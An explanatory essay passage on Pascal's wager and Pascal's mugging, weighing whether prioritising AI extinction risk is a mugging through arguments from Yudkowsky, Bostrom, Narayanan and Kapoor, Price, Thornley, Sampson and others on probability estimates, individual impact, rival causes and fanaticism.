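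The argument about value works only if the wagerer has to believe in the slipper god, but this god only requires people to wear slippers, which someone could do while thinking the god almost certainly doesn't exist. The argument about justice is more promising, though Pasternack admits that it depends on Kant being right about practical reason. Unlike assigning a lower probability, it would also answer the charge that the wager proves too much, because it excludes an unjust god from a two-column matrix too.

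However, a God who saves a cruel believer and turns away a kind unbeliever doesn't match happiness to moral worth either, so Kant's principle may exclude Pascal's God too. Pasternack suggests in a note that a relationship with a God who deserves worship might be a great good in itself, and that obeying even his more trivial commands might be a fair way to earn salvation. But an unbeliever who has honestly looked for evidence and found none isn't knowingly disobeying anyone, and it is hard to see how his unbelief could lower his moral worth.

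## Does the same objection count against giving priority to AI risk?

Some researchers and donors think preventing advanced AI from killing everyone should be one of the world's top priorities. Critics often compare their reasoning to Pascal's wager. But human extinction is usually treated as a finite loss, so a closer comparison is Pascal's mugging, in which someone with almost no credibility promises a finite reward so large that expected utility favours paying him.

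### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, introduced the problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for enormous numbers. 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, each the exponent of the one below.

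Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. It would give the stranger's story a tiny probability, because the story is complicated: our world would have to be a simulation that he can control from outside. But adding one more arrow to the number of victims hardly complicates the story, while it makes the number incomprehensibly larger. The probability can't shrink as fast as the number grows, so an AI that simply followed the calculation would pay. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

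Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with a reward instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers happy days of life in return. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 util. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep his promise. An offer of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be fair, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain from paying is

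1/(10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99 utils.

Pascal says that critics of the wager named after him have made him doubt whether infinite values exist. The mugger assures him that his own powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

### When do rival promises cancel out?

Yudkowsky thought the many-gods objection was an easy answer to the original wager, because one can argue that the infinite rewards of rival gods cancel out. If the rewards are finite, whether they cancel out depends on their sizes.

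Suppose a second stranger promises Pascal the same 1,000 quadrillion days if he keeps his wallet. If Pascal finds both strangers equally credible, the promises cancel and he should keep his money. If he finds the second stranger half as credible, keeping the wallet brings an expected 50 utils from that promise, and paying is still better by 100 − 50 − 1 = 49. The second stranger could offset this by promising twice as much. In Cargile's parody, making up a rival was enough, but here a rival promise cancels the first only if its probability times its value is about the same.

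In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that the promises do cancel. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a passer-by points out that some other being might give Pascal the same reward for refusing. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility, but Pascal has no more reason to expect bliss from paying than from walking away. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, model it on the many-gods objection, and cite Cargile's 1966 article in a footnote. The arguments are similar, but this does not show that Cargile influenced Yudkowsky or the critics of AI-risk priority.

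The mugger protests that his word must count as some evidence. Hiller and Hasan reply that a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that he is lying. They don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. For example, a frivolous drive has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so those possibilities don't cancel out.

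In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Balfour doubts that remote possibilities ever balance exactly. In his example, a mugger who wants Pascal to buy him a pint of beer claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the price of one more pint will keep the brewery's vaccine laboratory running. Pascal puts the chance that the plague is real at one in a billion and, if it is, the chance that the pint will stop it at one in a million. Buying the pint therefore has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving the ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, which is ten lives on average. Even if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, the pint still saves a tenth of a life on average.

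The mugger then warns Pascal that his weekly shopping could also end the world. On the way to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents a story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might put a future leader in a reckless mood. The mugger answers that the two stories needn't be equally likely, and that even the smallest difference in probability would decide the matter. The mugger is right about the arithmetic, but Pascal can't tell which shop is safer, so he has no reason to change his plans. Acting on a remote danger requires evidence that the action is more likely to help than to harm.

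### Critics of AI-risk priority

In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow describes a public discussion with Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of the methods behind today's AI. Bengio repeatedly insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. This struck Doctorow as "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager", and he asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He writes that the world has spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build such a machine, and that no failure would convince the believers to stop. But this is a better objection to investors betting on superhuman AI than to Bengio, who wants safeguards in case they succeed.

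The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the two arguments more closely in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Some people, they write, consider extinction unfathomably bad because it would prevent all the lives that might ever follow. It would then have to be everyone's top priority all the time, however unlikely it was. Critics who mention Pascal may be making any of these claims:

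- An AI catastrophe is very improbable.
- One person or donor has almost no chance of preventing it, and the effort looks worthwhile only because the value at stake is astronomical.
- Equally speculative causes could claim the same priority.

Only the claim about other causes has the form of Cargile's argument, which turned on the rivals that the same reasoning would support.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

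Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* reviews a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent machines will inevitably kill everyone. The review calls this "an extraordinary claim" and finds no extraordinary evidence for it. But a person can deny that this outcome is inevitable and still think the danger is serious.

Defenders usually reply that the probabilities people give are nothing like the mugger's. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another. As Narayanan and Kapoor report, the groups gave these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

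| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

AI has advanced a lot since then, so these figures may no longer reflect either group's views. Still, even 0.38% is 38 trillion times the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger.

Other estimates are higher. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström denies that he is making a Pascal's-wager argument and puts the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe over the next 100 years near 10%, as the philosopher Toby Ord had done in 2020. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the writer Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years, and getting answers such as 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%. The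 poll was informal, and Brennan recognises that people who find the danger less convincing tend to take other jobs. Brennan's own guess is about 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust any of these numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids with physics and records of smaller impacts. Nothing similar exists for extinction by AI. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse.

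A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that numerical forecasts at least make people accountable, because others can see who keeps predicting AI progress correctly. That helps with questions that are answered within a few years, but if a forecast of extinction were correct, no one would be alive to check it.

However, unreliable estimates of a risk don't show that the risk is low. A critic who compares AI risk to the mugging needs a probability as small as one in a billion, and if nobody can justify 3%, nobody can justify that figure either. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) argues that people who want to dismiss the danger bear the burden of proof. In safety engineering, the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, its engineers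 warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers later put the real figure at about one in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard for AI, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He admits that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed a large enough harm, which is the same tactic the mugger uses. He answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on those estimates being roughly right, though not precise. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a fair point that delaying a launch sacrifices less than restricting a whole technology. They would rather governments chose policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible.

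### How much difference can one person make?

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't show that anyone can do much about it. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or hell on tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a Pascal's mugging, because handing over your wallet is almost certain to make no difference. Thornley argues that the number that matters is the probability that you prevent an AI catastrophe, rather than p(doom), the probability that one happens.

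He thinks this probability is high enough, since most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. That isn't strong evidence, because most people are equally close to a central banker but have never changed an interest rate.

A reader responded to Thornley by asking whether voting, or searching for a breakthrough in cancer treatment, is a Pascal's mugging. One vote rarely decides an election, but voting can be worthwhile because the result affects so many people. Another reader objected that voters also help sustain democracy and that cancer researchers make real breakthroughs every year, whereas it is hard to know whether work on AI safety has achieved anything. The comparison does show that a small chance of success isn't enough to make an effort unreasonable. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure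 themselves or take precautions against one-in-a-million risks.

Suppose someone's career has one chance in a million of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill all 8 billion people alive. The career would save 8,000 lives on average, without counting future generations. If the chance were one in a quadrillion, the average would be 0.000008 lives, and only the value of a vast future could justify the career.

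Bostrom has made an argument of that sort himself. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes his estimate that the future could hold the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Even if this has only a 1% chance of being right, he argued, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than a billion lives many times over. The product is

10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives.

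A reader of Brennan's essay pointed out that this huge future is what critics often find improbable. A high risk of extinction from AI makes that future even less probable, so quoting a high figure doesn't answer those critics, only people who think a danger to people alive today is too unlikely to matter.

Work on AI safety could also backfire. Another reader told Thornley that many people in the field think some respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones, and Thornley agreed that this possibility has to count. If a career has one chance in a million of preventing a catastrophe and 0.9 in a million of causing one, the net benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 800. If the chances are equal, the net benefit is zero. The possibility of causing a catastrophe is the closest parallel in AI risk to a god who favours sceptics, and a person can't answer this objection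 by quoting p(doom) either.

### Could other causes claim the same priority?

In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen imagines a world that gives vast resources to anyone who claims to be an alien in need. Con artists would soon take everything. Cohen would tell a claimant that he is willing to help in principle, but needs some evidence because he has to save his resources for a real alien. Brennan thinks anyone who acts on one-in-a-sextillion chances must also consider whether human extinction might be good, because wise and ecstatically happy crabs could evolve afterwards.

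Like Cargile's gods, these cases are easy to invent. But when the stakes are finite and similar in size, expected utility already takes the probabilities into account, so we don't need a tie-breaking rule to choose between the cases. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends that, before acting on a small chance of a huge loss, we look for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is at least as large.

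AI does better in this comparison than happy crabs. Brennan points out that people who develop batteries or malaria vaccines would be baffled if asked whether their work might kill everyone, while many AI developers say that theirs might. Price mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell as one of several leading figures who are worried. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the field then reinforces their belief. This weakens the testimony, but no comparable group of experts is warning about alien visitors.

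An inventor of causes could still try to make up for a low probability with higher stakes. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and an imaginary danger has a one in a trillion chance of happening, the imaginary danger has to be ten billion times as bad to match AI's expected harm. That is hard to claim if the argument is about people alive today, because no danger can kill more than all of them. But if the argument is about future lives, there is no obvious limit to how many the inventor can say are at stake.

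Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are more serious rivals. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, compared with 1 in 10 for AI. But these rivals don't show that concern about AI is absurd, because governments can spend money on several dangers at once. Pascal's unbeliever can't worship several gods if each demands exclusive loyalty.

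### Should tiny probabilities count at all?

Fanaticism, in philosophy, is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough value beats any certain modest value. Few people find this attractive, but it is hard to avoid. If you were sure of one extra year of happy life and someone offered you a 99% chance of ten years instead, you would probably accept, as most people would. Each later offer makes the prize ten times larger and multiplies your chance of winning it by 0.99. After 3,000 swaps, you have about one chance in 12 trillion of a life of 10^3000 years. If each swap was an improvement, and improvements add up, this gamble is better than the certain year.

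Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism with reasoning of this kind, and Hiller and Hasan cite him among the philosophers who argue against ignoring small probabilities. To avoid his conclusion, you have to either refuse one of the swaps, which offers ten times as much for a slightly lower chance, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every theory of risky choice either has one of these drawbacks or implies fanaticism.

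Bradley Monton, whom Hiller and Hasan also cite, would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. If the cut-off were one in a quadrillion, Bostrom's Pascal could keep his wallet, and a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe would still count. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) defends a cut-off but calls its exact position somewhat arbitrary. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that the chance of his knocking Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, yet Pascal would be foolish to ignore all of those moments. People would therefore have to add up such chances before applying a cut-off, and it isn't always clear which ones to add together.

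*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a different rule, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some of them. Paying the mugger gives Pascal a better chance of a quadrillion happy days, but keeping the wallet gives him a better chance of at least one happy day, so neither option dominates and he is free to refuse. On its own, the rule would also let people refuse many sensible gambles. *Exceeding Expectations* rules out most of these refusals by including people's uncertainty about everything else that affects how well things turn out.

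### Heaven and hell

Eric Sampson, a philosopher at Purdue University, brings the argument back to religion in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell* (2025). He addresses secular longtermists, people without religious beliefs who give great moral weight to the far future and often want to prevent existential catastrophes for that reason. If they act on small chances of vast losses, he argues, they should also worry that trillions of people might go to hell for rejecting the true religion, since hell would last for ever and extinction is only a finite loss.

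Sampson doesn't think the probability that hell exists is negligible. Christians and Muslims make up about 57% of the world's population, and in a 2020 survey almost 19% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism. He assumes that a third of those philosophers believe in hell, which would be about 6% of a notably sceptical profession. Longtermists must then either support efforts to save souls, such as missionary work, or stop giving priority to AI and other dangers whose expected losses are no greater than hell's.

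As one reader pointed out, his use of the survey is weak because the 6% who believe in hell needn't be as sceptical as philosophers in general. But a low probability doesn't help a longtermist much if the loss is infinite. Limiting the argument to people alive today blocks the inventor of causes, but it doesn't help here, because those people could go to hell too.

Sampson answers the many-gods objection with the tie-breaking rule and suggests dividing resources between religions according to their probabilities. But the same reader objected that converting someone to the wrong religion might send that person to hell, so missionary money could do infinite harm as well as infinite good. Another reader, Ozzie Gooen, invented a "Pascal optimal" religion in which an infinite number of people go to hell whenever one person fails judgment. He argued that if the size of the threat is what matters,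 this religion should take priority over Christianity and Islam.

Longtermists can use these replies against Sampson only if they also apply them to their own causes. If they reject missionary work because nobody knows whether it would save more souls than it damned, they have to show that AI safety work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. And if they don't accept the size of Gooen's hell as decisive, they can't treat the prospect of 10^52 future lives as decisive either.
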